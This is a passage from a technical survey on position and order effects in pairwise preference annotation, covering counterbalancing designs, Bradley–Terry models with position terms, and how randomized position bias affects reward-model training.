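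A Williams design needs as many orders as there are items if that number is even, and twice as many if it is odd. *Ptolemy* (2026) therefore used six orders to compare three interfaces for exploring data. It assigned two of its 12 participants to each order, so each interface appeared four times in each position. For larger sets, MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues (1989) give tables of Williams designs for studies in which each person judges a series of samples, in *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation*.

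The basic Williams design balances only the effect of the item immediately before. Williams also gives designs that balance the effects of all earlier items, which would take 12 orders for four items. Penn State considers these designs impractical and usually unnecessary, because earlier items rarely matter if the most recent one doesn't. More commonly, annotators drop out, which breaks the balance unless the project gives their orders to other people. With hundreds of annotators, giving each one a separate random order is simpler and achieves nearly the same balance.

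### Too many items for one annotator

When there are too many items for one person to judge, the project can give each person a smaller set, or block. In a balanced incomplete block design, every item appears equally often and every two items appear in the same block equally often. For example, seven translation systems fit into seven blocks of three:

ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB, GAC.

Each system appears three times, once in each position, and is compared with every other system exactly once. This avoids the uneven mix of opponents that Bojar and colleagues found in the WMT rankings.

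These seven orders don't balance carry-over, but the project can do so by giving each block to six people, one for each possible order of its three systems. Every system then comes immediately after every other exactly twice. This requires 42 annotators, who each judge three translations. The R Project's software package *crossdes* (2013) can build such combinations of incomplete blocks and Williams designs.

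In paired comparisons, each block has only two items. Five items make ten pairs, or 20 if the project shows both orders. *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs* groups the 20 into rings, such as AB, BC, CD, DE and EA, in which every item comes first once and second once. Adding a ring that skips one letter each time (AC, BD, CE, DA, EB) covers all ten pairs, with every item first twice and second twice. This balances each item's positions without showing any pair in both orders. A project with room for only five comparisons can use either ring, since each is balanced on its own.

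The project also has to decide the order of the pairs themselves. In 1934, R. T. Ross published orders that keep repeated appearances of an item as far apart as possible and put each item on the left as often as on the right. Cloete, Cloete and von Gadow, in *An algorithm for presenting pairs in optimum orders*, give a method for constructing them. Their example for five items, with letters in place of numbers, is

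AB, EC, DA, CB, DE, AC, BD, EA, CD, BE.

No response appears in two successive pairs, so the annotator's opinion of it in one comparison can't carry straight into the next. Each response appears twice on the left and twice on the right.

If all annotators use the same Ross order, however, they share any carry-over or drift it causes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, used a looser rule, shuffling the tasks within each participant's assignment but never asking about the same advertised product or company twice in a row. Spacing also has a drawback when responses are long, because annotators forget more of a response before they see it again and may need to reread it. Most preference datasets don't need Ross orders, since each new pair usually answers a different prompt.

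### Swapped duplicates or new pairs

Showing every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* gives this number as n(n − 1) for n items, or half that if each pair appears only once. For ten items, that is 90 judgments instead of 45.

On a fixed budget, labeling each pair in both orders leaves fewer pairs to label. Suppose a project can afford 10,000 labels to compare two evenly matched models. It can label 10,000 pairs once in random order, or 5,000 pairs in both orders. A second label on a pair adds less information than a label on a new pair, because it often matches the first. If s is the swap consistency, the 5,000 pairs labeled in both orders estimate the average win rate about as precisely as 10,000/(2s) labels on different pairs.

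| Swap consistency | Number of single labels with the same precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 |
| 68% | 7,353 |
| 80% | 6,250 |
| 90% | 5,556 |

Asking annotators to judge every pair twice wastes more of a project's budget when the annotators are more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual experts comparing paintings agreed with themselves on 78.3% to 93.3% of repeated pairs. At that level of consistency, duplicating every pair would waste more than a third of the budget, while a typical human position bias reduces a randomized project's precision by well under 1%. Comparisons can also be slow. The same study needed about 108 hours of expert time for comparisons and only seven for separate ratings.

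The trade-off is less certain when training a reward model, since a model might learn more from 5,000 reliable labels than from 10,000 noisy ones. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) tested a similar choice for object detection. On a fixed budget, repeated labels reduced performance only slightly, but they were worth having only with training methods designed for several annotators. This is weak evidence about preference data, because drawing boxes around objects is different from choosing between responses.

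Duplicates are still useful for finding annotators whose position biases cancel out in the average, and a project doesn't need many of them. If swap consistency is 80%, 500 duplicated pairs are enough to estimate it to within about 3.5 percentage points. Another 500 repeated in their original order would show how much of the inconsistency is unrelated to position. The two sets together would use a tenth of a 10,000-label budget.

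Swapping even a tenth of the pairs can add a lot of work. Watts and colleagues had three people judge each of their roughly 1,970 swapped pairs and estimated that each judgment took about five minutes, which adds up to around 490 hours. Their other check, position share, needed no extra judgments.

### When rotating the text made no difference

Order can also matter inside a single text, if annotators read the beginning and skim the rest. Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering*, had reason to suspect this because the words that matched the answers in an earlier dataset of search questions were mostly near the start of each passage.

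For the FiRA dataset, 87 computer science students read snippets of up to 130 words and selected the words that answered a question. The software showed the snippets of each document in random order. It also rotated half of the snippets by cutting the text in two and putting the second half first. The researchers mapped the selected words back to their original places. If students had paid most attention to whatever came first, they would have selected more words from the start of the unrotated snippets and more from the middle of the rotated ones.

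Hofstätter and colleagues conclude that their annotators had no bias towards the beginning of the text and that rotating it was unnecessary. The rotation also did some harm, because students were less likely to select sentences that it had split.

The rotation did reveal a different position effect. Students selected fewer words from the first and last tenth of a snippet, and in the rotated snippets this dip moved to the words around the cut, which were now at the edges of the display. Hofstätter and colleagues suspect that sentences at the edges were harder to judge without the surrounding text, and plan to show the neighbouring sentences.

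These results apply to short texts that fit on a phone screen, and to a task that made students search each text for an answer. They don't show that people comparing two long responses read both to the end. Swapping whole responses also avoids the harm that rotation did, because it leaves every sentence intact.

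## Statistical models that estimate and remove order effects

Counterbalancing leaves order effects in individual labels, but a researcher can try to estimate and subtract them. The same methods can help with a dataset collected without counterbalancing.

### The position term as an intercept

In Davidson and Beaver's model, the log-odds that the first item wins are Δ + δ. This is a logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Each comparison is a row of data with a column for every item. The first item's column contains 1, the second item's contains −1 and the rest contain 0. The weight that the regression estimates for each column is that item's score, and the intercept, a constant added to every row's weighted sum, is δ.

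With two items, the calculation is easy to do by hand. Suppose that annotators compare A and B 100 times in each order:

| Order | Chose A | Chose B | Log-odds of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 70 | 30 | 0.85 |
| B first | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |

If Δ is A's score minus B's, the first row gives Δ + δ and the second gives Δ − δ. Half the sum of these two values is Δ = 0.63, and half their difference is δ = 0.22. Without a position effect, A would win about 65% of the time.

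The standard error of δ here is 0.15, so the estimate from these 200 comparisons is not distinguishable from zero. For closely matched items, the standard error is roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. A project therefore needs about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a δ of 0.2.

With more items, software adjusts the scores and δ until the predicted number of wins equals the actual number, both for each item and for the first position (*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*). *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), a guide to a software package, fits the model to games between seven baseball teams. The home advantage is 0.30 (standard error 0.13), which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. Leaving it out keeps the teams in the same order but makes the gaps between their scores 2% to 3% smaller.

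The gaps shrink because averaging over the two orders pulls win rates towards 50%. In the table the pull is negligible. But if δ were 2 and Δ stayed the same, A would win 93% of comparisons when it came first and 20% when it came second. The average would be 57%, compared with 65% without a position effect. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this model the average is always closer to 50% than the underlying preference, unless the items are equal or δ is zero. Averaging never changes which of two items is ahead.

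### When the data cannot reveal the position effect

If A always comes first, the researcher has only the top row of the table and cannot separate Δ from δ. Adding items may not help. If a project always shows its three new chatbots before three old ones, raising δ by 0.2 and lowering every new chatbot's score by 0.2 leaves all predictions unchanged.

Researchers can estimate δ from some designs even when each pair appears in only one order. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, adding up the log-odds that the first item wins in each pair cancels the scores and leaves 3δ. In a general test from Cai and colleagues, the comparisons must link all the items and contain at least one loop with a nonzero total. To find the total, the researcher follows the loop from item to item, adding 1 for each step from the item shown first to the item shown second and subtracting 1 for each step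 the other way. A pair shown in both orders is the shortest such loop, with a total of 2.

Loops of three or more items can separate position effects from preferences only if the Bradley–Terry model is right. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because of what the items contain, and this cycle would appear in the regression as a position effect. Showing pairs in both orders avoids this problem. In most datasets for training reward models, each response appears in only one pair, so there are no loops between responses, and researchers have to rely on randomizing the order.

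### Adding ties, annotators and time

When annotators can declare a tie, the simplest solution is to count it as half a win for each item. This works well for estimating scores but gives no probability of a tie. The alternative is to add a threshold, h, and assume that annotators call a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than h. Then

P(first wins) = σ(Δ + δ − h) and P(second wins) = σ(−Δ − δ − h).

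For two equal items with δ = 0.2 and h = 0.5, the first item wins 43% of comparisons, the second wins 33%, and 24% are ties. The choice of method may matter little when ties are rare. In *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, Cattelan (2012) applied both methods, without a position term, to 303 students' choices between six business schools and got nearly the same scores.

Extra thresholds extend the model to graded answers. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) describes models for scales that run from strongly preferring one item to strongly preferring the other. The thresholds are usually symmetrical, so "slightly better" covers the same range on both sides. This assumes that position shifts every grade in the same way. In HelpSteer2, most of Response 2's lead came from slight preferences, so a researcher could check whether asymmetrical thresholds fit better.

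Annotators may also differ in their position habits. Giving each one a separate term, δₐ, seems natural, but most annotators label too few pairs to estimate it well. Someone who chose the left response ten times out of ten would get an infinite estimate. The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the group's average:

shrunken δₐ = w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average), where w = v/(v + s²).

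Here v is the variance of the true terms across annotators and s is the standard error of this annotator's estimate. Suppose the average is 0.2 and the true terms have a standard deviation of 0.5, so v is 0.25. An annotator who chooses left in 75% of comparisons between equal items has an estimate of 1.10. The shrunken value is 0.59 if they judged 16 pairs and 0.94 if they judged 100.

The fitted v is useful in itself because it is large when annotators have strong but opposite position habits, even if their average δ is zero. Existing methods mostly shrink other quantities. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) fits one δ for everyone and shrinks the items' scores. The judge-level terms that Cattelan reviews model differences in how people value the same item, not differences in how position affects them.

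A fuller model adds the other influences to the log-odds that the first item wins:

(1 − ηt)Δ + δₐ + θq + βx + κt.

| Term | What it represents | What the project needs |
|---|---|---|
| δₐ | The annotator's own position habit | Annotator IDs and a random order for each person |
| θq | A position effect that changes with the pair's average quality, q | Separate quality ratings |
| βx | The pull of the previous choice (x is 1 after choosing the first item, −1 after the second) | The order of each annotator's tasks |
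| κt | A position effect that changes with time in the session, t | Timestamps |
| ηt | Less attention to quality as the session goes on | Timestamps and separate quality ratings |

A regression that includes κt but not ηt could miss fatigue that makes annotators guess without favouring a side. Estimating q requires separate ratings because comparisons show only differences between answers. Two excellent answers to one prompt can produce the same choices as two terrible answers to another.

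### Where the intercept would go in Arena's regression

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by the group that ran the site, describes how it calculates the scores. The model on the left is coded as +1 and the one on the right as −1, and the outcome is 1 if the left model wins. The post then adds "style" terms for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages:

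P(left wins) = σ(Δ + style terms).

A position effect would enter as a constant, δ, inside the brackets: Δ + style terms + δ. The published formula has no such constant, but software often adds an intercept by default, so the formula alone does not show whether the code included one in 2024 or includes one now.

If the site assigns sides at random, leaving out the position intercept δ should do little harm to the rankings, because a model on the left in one contest may be on the right in the next. Style effects don't average out this way, since a model that writes long answers has that advantage in every contest. Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th, and length was by far the most important style feature. Fitting δ would still be worthwhile, because it adds only one parameter and would measure position bias in a very large set of human votes.

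### Whether the effect is constant

All of these corrections depend on how the position effect varies between items. Glickman tested this on 24,888 games from 14 US Open chess tournaments, treating playing White as the equivalent of being presented first. He let White's advantage vary with the average strength of the two players, as the order effect does in the sensation-weighting model. In games between equally strong players that didn't end in a draw, White won an estimated 54.5% at average strength and 55.4% when both players were two points stronger. The 95% interval for the change was zero to twice the estimate, so a constant advantage would have been a good approximation.

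Glickman's measure of fit, the deviance information criterion, supported the varying effect much more strongly. But among the models whose draw rates also varied with strength, it ranked one with no advantage for White above one with a constant advantage, even though White clearly had an advantage, so the interval is probably more reliable.

Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) got a very different result with an AI judge. In *PRISM*, a paper unrelated to the human preference dataset of that name, they had a model called Jev score 16 summaries of a news article at once. They did this for 100 articles, using 32 orders of the summaries for each. Half of the orders were rotations of one random sequence, so each summary appeared once in every position, and the other half were rotations of the reverse sequence.

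Additive position effects, which raise or lower every summary in a given position by the same amount, explained 2.7% of the variance that order caused, while the interaction between order and summary explained 93%. Moving to another position helped some summaries and hurt others, so subtracting an average for each position would have left nearly all of that variance.

Averaging Jev's rankings over eight orders, instead of using one, raised their correlation with human experts' rankings from 0.587 to 0.647, the same correlation as when Jev scored each summary separately. Counterbalancing can therefore reduce an interaction that a model with only position terms would miss.

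Some of the interaction could be carry-over from particular summaries, so the 93% may not come from position alone. Rotating a sequence keeps almost every summary next to the same neighbours, and reversing it changes which neighbour comes first.

People may not show the same pattern as Jev, because Jev received all 16 summaries in one text and scored them in one call, while an annotator usually reads and scores one at a time and may be able to look back. But Wang and Pananjady's experiment with large and small circles showed that people can produce strong interactions too.

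A comparable human experiment could use a Williams design, which needs 16 orders for 16 summaries. If ten people rated the summaries in each order, 160 people would provide 2,560 ratings. Differences between people who saw the same order would measure the variation due to taste and inconsistency. Researchers could then divide the rest among position, the preceding summary and their interactions with each summary.

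For pairwise choices, the equivalent test is whether δ varies from pair to pair. A project could have 100 people judge each of 50 close pairs in one order and another 100 judge them in the other, for 10,000 judgments in total. Chance alone would give the 50 estimates of δ a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the true values also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.2, that of the estimates would rise to about 0.24, an increase that would be easy to detect. Watts and colleagues' swapped pairs had only three people per order, too few to estimate δ for any one pair.

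### Combining AI judgments with a few human ones

Cai and colleagues use the position term to make cheap AI judgments stand in for scarce human ones. Their method, DIAL, has three stages:

1. It fits a Bradley–Terry model with a separate position term for each AI judge, and keeps only the scores.
2. It looks for the pattern that the judges' scores have in common.
3. It uses human comparisons to adjust this pattern towards human preferences.

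The third stage needs fewer human labels because it has less to estimate. Ranking 20 chatbots from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 score differences. If human scores follow the same pattern as the AI consensus, the only unknown is how strongly they follow it, which in theory cuts the expected error, measured as excess prediction loss, to about a nineteenth. If people's preferences differ from the consensus, collecting more human labels does not remove the mismatch. One version of DIAL therefore gives human comparisons more weight when they conflict with the AI judgments.

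The researchers tested DIAL with 21 AI judges on three sets of human preferences and collected over 410,000 AI judgments in both orders. One test used five order-sensitive judges and swapped the order of only 5% of the pairs. A method that pooled the judgments without regard to order became much less accurate at predicting human choices, while DIAL remained stable. On the Chatbot Arena data, DIAL's rankings agreed well with people's even when it had fewer than 800 human comparisons, too few for the human-only model to give finite scores in every trial. A rival method that started from the same corrected AI scores did about as well given enough human data to work, so the advantage over human labels alone does not depend on how DIAL combines them with the AI scores.

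DIAL's model of the human comparisons has no position term. This should matter little if people saw the responses in random order. But if one chatbot usually came first, DIAL would remove the AI judges' position bias and then adjust their scores towards human labels that still contained position bias. Adding a position term δ for the human comparisons would address this, provided that the dataset records which response came first and the human comparisons pass the same loop test.

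## Is randomized position bias harmless for reward learning?

A project that randomizes which response comes first still collects some labels that position decided. The case for ignoring this rests on four premises:

1. Position is independent of content, so a good response is as likely to come first as a bad one.
2. The reward model scores each response without seeing its position.
3. Averaged over the two orders, annotators still choose the better response more often than the worse one.
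4. The remaining loss is only noise, which more data can overcome.

The argument is nearly right for position biases as small as those found in people. It is weaker for strong biases, biases that differ between responses, and reward models that read both responses together.

### Position and content

Randomizing the order of every pair separately makes position independent of content. But if model A's responses come first in a fraction q of its comparisons with an equally good model B, A gains an advantage of about (2q − 1)δ, where δ is the size of the position bias. With q = 0.6 and the PRISM-X bias of δ = 0.17, the advantage is 0.034. This is small, but more data will not reduce it, and the reward model may learn it as a preference for anything A's responses have in common, such as their length.

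Position can also become correlated with response content after randomization. If annotators tend to abandon a pair when the first response is long, long responses will come second more often in the pairs they finish.

Showing every annotator the same random order keeps position independent of content, but a majority vote then strengthens the bias. In the earlier example of five annotators, voting had the same effect as raising δ from 0.2 to 0.38.

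### What the reward model sees

A standard reward model reads one response at a time, and its training data record only which response won, so it cannot score a response higher for coming first. Some newer reward models read both responses together and can develop their own position bias.

Kirin's network showed a bias toward the first reply even though the training software swapped the replies at random. After the second of five passes through the training data, it preferred the first reply in 75.8% of test pairs. The bias had vanished by the fourth pass. Human position bias is an unlikely cause, because the random swaps removed any link between the order given to the network and the order shown to the annotators.

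Larger models can have the same problem. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the responses changed one model's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 75.8% to 29.6%. The paper's own model, trained with random orders, was much more stable. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a pairwise reward model at first favoured the later response. Its choices moved towards an even split during reinforcement learning, though this does not by itself prove that the bias had gone. Scoring each pair in both orders, as Kirin did, removes any constant preference for one position but requires twice as many judgments.

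### Averaging over the two orders

When each order is equally likely, the chance that annotators choose a response that is better by Δ is

P̄(Δ) = ½[σ(Δ + δ) + σ(Δ − δ)].

Both terms rise with Δ, so P̄ does too. At Δ = 0, P̄ is ½[σ(δ) + σ(−δ)], which equals ½ because σ(−δ) = 1 − σ(δ). Annotators therefore choose the better response more than half the time, however strong the bias is.

A standard reward model leaves out the position effect δ, so with enough data it learns the reward difference that would produce P̄ if δ were zero. This difference is log[P̄/(1 − P̄)], and its shrinkage relative to Δ is called attenuation.

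If position caused the whole gap between Response 1 and Response 2 in HelpSteer2, the magnitude of δ would be about 0.13. Its sign does not matter, because P̄ is the same for δ and −δ. For responses one point apart, P̄ would then be 0.730, compared with 0.731 without bias. With δ = 2, which is more typical of a badly biased AI judge, P̄ would be 0.611.

| True difference (Δ) | Fitted difference if δ = 0.13 | Fitted difference if δ = 2 |
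|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.498 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.994 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.992 | 1.83 |

### How the ranking can still change

In the last column, a true difference of 1 shrinks by 55%, but a difference of 3 shrinks by only 39%. Uneven shrinkage can put responses in the wrong order when the data link them through different chains of comparisons.

Suppose that A is 1.5 points better than M, and M is 1.5 points better than C, so A is 3.0 points above C. B is 2.9 points above C. Annotators compare A with M, M with C, and B with C, but never A with B. If δ = 2, each step of 1.5 shrinks to 0.727, while the single step of 2.9 shrinks to 1.75. The Bradley–Terry model adds up the steps:

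| Response | True score above C | Fitted score above C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.727 + 0.727 = 1.45 |
| B | 2.9 | 1.75 |

B now ranks above A. More labels will not correct this, because the figures already assume unlimited data. With δ = 0.13, A's fitted score is 2.989 and a response truly 3.0 points above C would get 2.992 through a direct comparison, so B could overtake A only if the two were within about 0.003 of each other.

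The Bradley–Terry model fits these three comparisons perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the problem. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) tests whether fitted scores predict new comparisons as well as raw win rates do, and it similarly warns that a judge with a stable position bias can look internally consistent.

Adding δ to the model solves the problem if the project recorded the positions. If it did not, a more flexible model might help. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces σ with a rising curve learned from the data. This suits P̄, which also rises but has a different shape from σ. But three comparisons are far too few to learn the curve, and preference datasets with one comparison per prompt may not link enough responses to learn it either.

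### Position as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences annotators but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or whether they were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. A response's position also fits this definition.

They prove that if every pair is equally likely to be compared, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their Borda count, which is an item's average chance of beating the others. A constant δ therefore cannot change the ranking in such a dataset. If A is better than B, A has a higher P̄ against every other item and beats B more than half the time, so its average is higher. The previous example went wrong because annotators compared only some of the pairs. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong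 and Rinaldo, 2021) shows that the accuracy of Bradley–Terry scores generally depends on which items are compared with which.

But comparing every pair is not enough if δ depends on the response. For example, A might be so long that annotators skim whichever response comes second in any comparison that includes A. Let δ be 2 in comparisons that include A and 0 in the others, and let the true scores of A, B and C be 2.2, 2.0 and 0.

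| Comparison | δ | How often the better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | A wins 52% |
| A and C | 2 | A wins 77% |
| B and C | 0 | B wins 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But A's average win rate is 64% and B's is 68%, so a Bradley–Terry model without δ ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that hidden context can have this effect, and that no method can always recover the average value people place on each item from comparison outcomes alone. Position is easier to deal with than most hidden context because software can record it. With a δ of 0.2 instead of 2, the order in this example would change only if A and B were within about 0.003 points of each other.

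Position bias shrinks the estimated score differences between responses even when annotators' biases average to zero. If half of the annotators have δ = 2 and half have δ = −2, score differences shrink exactly as if everyone had δ = 2. Annotators who always choose by position distort the scores differently. If they provide 10% of the labels and the others are unbiased, a true difference of 1 shrinks by 11% and a difference of 3 by 24%, because even an outstanding response can win only 95% of the time.

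A position bias that grows when responses are close in quality is less of a concern for the ranking. It shrinks small differences more than large ones, but the better response still wins more often.

### Pairs with inconsistent verdicts

A project that shows each pair in both orders must decide what to do when the verdict changes. Awuni and colleagues found that the verdict changed in 55.4% of pairs across their AI judges. They counted these pairs as ties, which they note discards real preferences along with position bias. Since a tie counts as half a win for each response, the average result is again P̄, with the same attenuation.

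Another option is to discard inconsistent pairs. If the two judgments are independent, the odds that the better response is the winner in a remaining pair are

[σ(Δ + δ)σ(Δ − δ)] / [σ(−Δ − δ)σ(−Δ + δ)] = e^(Δ + δ) × e^(Δ − δ) = e^(2Δ).

The position term cancels completely, but the fitted difference is now 2Δ. For two responses one point apart, the three ways of using the data give:

| Method | Fitted difference if δ = 0.13 | Fitted difference if δ = 2 | Pairs kept if δ = 2 |
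|---|---|---|---|
| Count inconsistent pairs as ties | 0.996 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Discard inconsistent pairs | 2 | 2 | 29% |
| Fit δ | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Doubling every difference leaves the ranking unchanged, but it becomes a problem if the project combines the filtered pairs with pairs that have only one label, because the two sets imply different scales. Filtering also removes close pairs more often than easy ones, so the reward model gets less training on the fine distinctions it may need to make later.

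### The cost in data and training

Attenuation makes small differences harder to detect. For nearly equal responses, fitted differences shrink to about c = 4σ(δ)[1 − σ(δ)] times their true size, while the random variation in the labels stays about the same. A project that ignores position therefore needs about 1/c² times as many comparisons as it would without position bias to reach the same precision. If it records position and fits δ, it needs about 1/c times as many.

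| δ | Comparisons needed, ignoring position | Comparisons needed, fitting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.5% more | 0.7% more |
| 2 | 5.7 times as many | 2.4 times as many |

Smaller score differences can also slow down the next stage of training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward model gives a language model's responses very similar scores, training can be extremely slow even when the scores rank the responses perfectly. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can then produce better results. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support this.

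Developers can correct for uniform shrinkage. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and developers can compensate by halving the penalty. But no single adjustment can correct scores that have shrunk by different proportions.

Bias that only adds noise is also not necessarily harmless. Label errors vary from pair to pair, but the reward model's mistakes are fixed once its training ends, so a language model can learn to produce the responses that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that policy training amplifies errors in this way, and that labels are noisier for ambiguous prompts. More labels reduce the reward model's mistakes, so the effect in practice depends on whether a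 project has enough of them.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers have tested how much noise reward learning can tolerate by deliberately flipping labels. We can compare these experiments with position bias by calculating what fraction p of labels, flipped at random, would lower the better response's win rate from σ(Δ) to P̄. For responses one point apart, p is about 0.2% if δ = 0.13 and 26% if δ = 2. Even a p of 10% would require a δ of about 1.1, enough for the first of two equal responses to win 75% of the time. Most of the experiments therefore involve much more noise than human position bias seems to produce.

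Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained four language models as reward models on each of four preference datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They describe the datasets as extremely tolerant of noise, but this overstates the tolerance in the worst case. A model that kept 79% of a best accuracy of 70% would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

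They also observed attenuation directly. As they flipped more labels, the predicted chance that the preferred response would win moved towards 50%. The predictions mostly weakened rather than reversed, which helps explain why accuracy changed less than the scores did.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) examined the finished language model instead in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used a large reward model as the standard of quality and trained a smaller language model directly on preference labels, some of which contradicted the reward model. When less than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against its original version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original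 model did not help.

Their experiment also compared errors that were equally likely in every pair with errors that were more common in close pairs, as errors from position bias are. Both kinds did similar harm at the same overall error rate, which suggests that a count of wrong labels is a reasonable guide to the effect of position bias.

Newer experiments mostly find the same gradual decline. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used graded preferences and replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of labels with arbitrary ones. Average scores on a reward-model benchmark were 0.804, 0.757 and 0.722, and fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when every label was arbitrary. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen. Performance still improved with model size as predicted, although the theory requires more comparisons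 when labels are noisy. These wrong labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people sometimes choose the worse response, so the experiment did not test errors that the model doesn't account for.

### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a more pessimistic assessment. The paper begins with choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the option they chose has been switched. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of the choices, they saw the response they had rejected, presented as their choice, and were asked to justify it. Participants pointed out the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases.

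This result is evidence that asking annotators to explain a choice will not reveal whether the recorded choice is the one they made. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are unreliable, because the participants had already chosen and ordinary projects do not switch the response afterwards. About a third of the justifications matched the response the person had originally picked, so some people remembered their reasons without noticing or reporting the switch.

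Wu then flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 pairs and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The main measure was the margin, the average score of preferred responses minus that of rejected ones. It fell to half its original size at 16.3% flipped labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy changed much less. For the smaller model:

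| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs where the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu concludes that the usual accuracy test can miss serious damage. The test is certainly insensitive, but a smaller margin does not always mean that learning has failed. Noisier labels justify less confidence, so a perfect Bradley–Terry learner would also halve its scores when 25% of labels are flipped for small differences, or about 15% for a difference of 3.

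More worryingly, the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random flips do not favour long responses, so the reward model seems to have relied more on superficial features as the labels became less informative. If strong position bias has the same effect, rescaling the scores will not fix it.

Wu also tested the reward models by using them to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, selection was no better than picking at random, though the flipped-label model's own scores for the responses it selected kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Both results are unavoidable at 50%, because the labels contain no information and the highest of 64 scores will still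 tend to exceed the highest of two. This test did not include reinforcement learning either.

### Errors concentrated in close pairs

Wu found much greater damage when the flipped labels were all in the closest 30% of pairs. These flips nearly eliminated the margin for both reward models, while flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Since position bias mostly affects close pairs, this might seem to show that random flips understate its harm.

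But flipping every label in a group teaches the reward model to prefer the worse response in those pairs. Randomized position bias doesn't do this on average, because P̄ stays above ½ whenever one response is better. Gao and colleagues' close-pair noise resembles randomized position bias more closely, and it did no more harm than other noise.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports nearly the opposite result. The 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made its reward model worse, and flipping their labels improved it. The two studies may have chosen different pairs. If preference strength can be negative, the lowest values will include clearly mislabeled pairs, and flipping those labels should help. Flipping labels that position decided at random would not help, because the new labels would be just as random.

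### Is there a preference to recover?

The harmlessness argument assumes that annotators have a preference, Δ, which position merely obscures. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), arguing that some annotators have no opinion about the responses they judge, and that others form one on the spot from whatever the task makes noticeable. In their view, the resulting inconsistencies are often systematic and so will not average out.

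Their most vivid evidence is 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same person rated an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. But they selected these cases for being inconsistent and classified them using their own view of what people could plausibly care about, so the figures do not show how often people lack a real preference.

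Another dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, provides evidence that the errors lean in one direction. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that filtering can change the conclusions drawn from a dataset, but not that the removed ratings were artefacts. Consistent and inconsistent raters may disagree about harm. The scale could also create part of the pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their ratings also don't measure the effect of the order in which two responses appear.

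Randomized position bias is an unusually easy case for the standard approach. When position is randomized, an annotator with no preference who always clicks left will choose each response half the time, which correctly represents indifference. These labels still shrink the differences that other annotators perceive, but they do not favour any type of response. The wording of a prompt and the tone of a response are not randomized, so their influence can favour some types of response over others.

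### Carry-over, drift and anchors

Much of the argument also applies to carry-over if each annotator sees the pairs in a separate random order. The effect of the previous choice, β, then favors the better response as often as the worse one, so the better response's average chance of winning is P̄ with β in place of δ.

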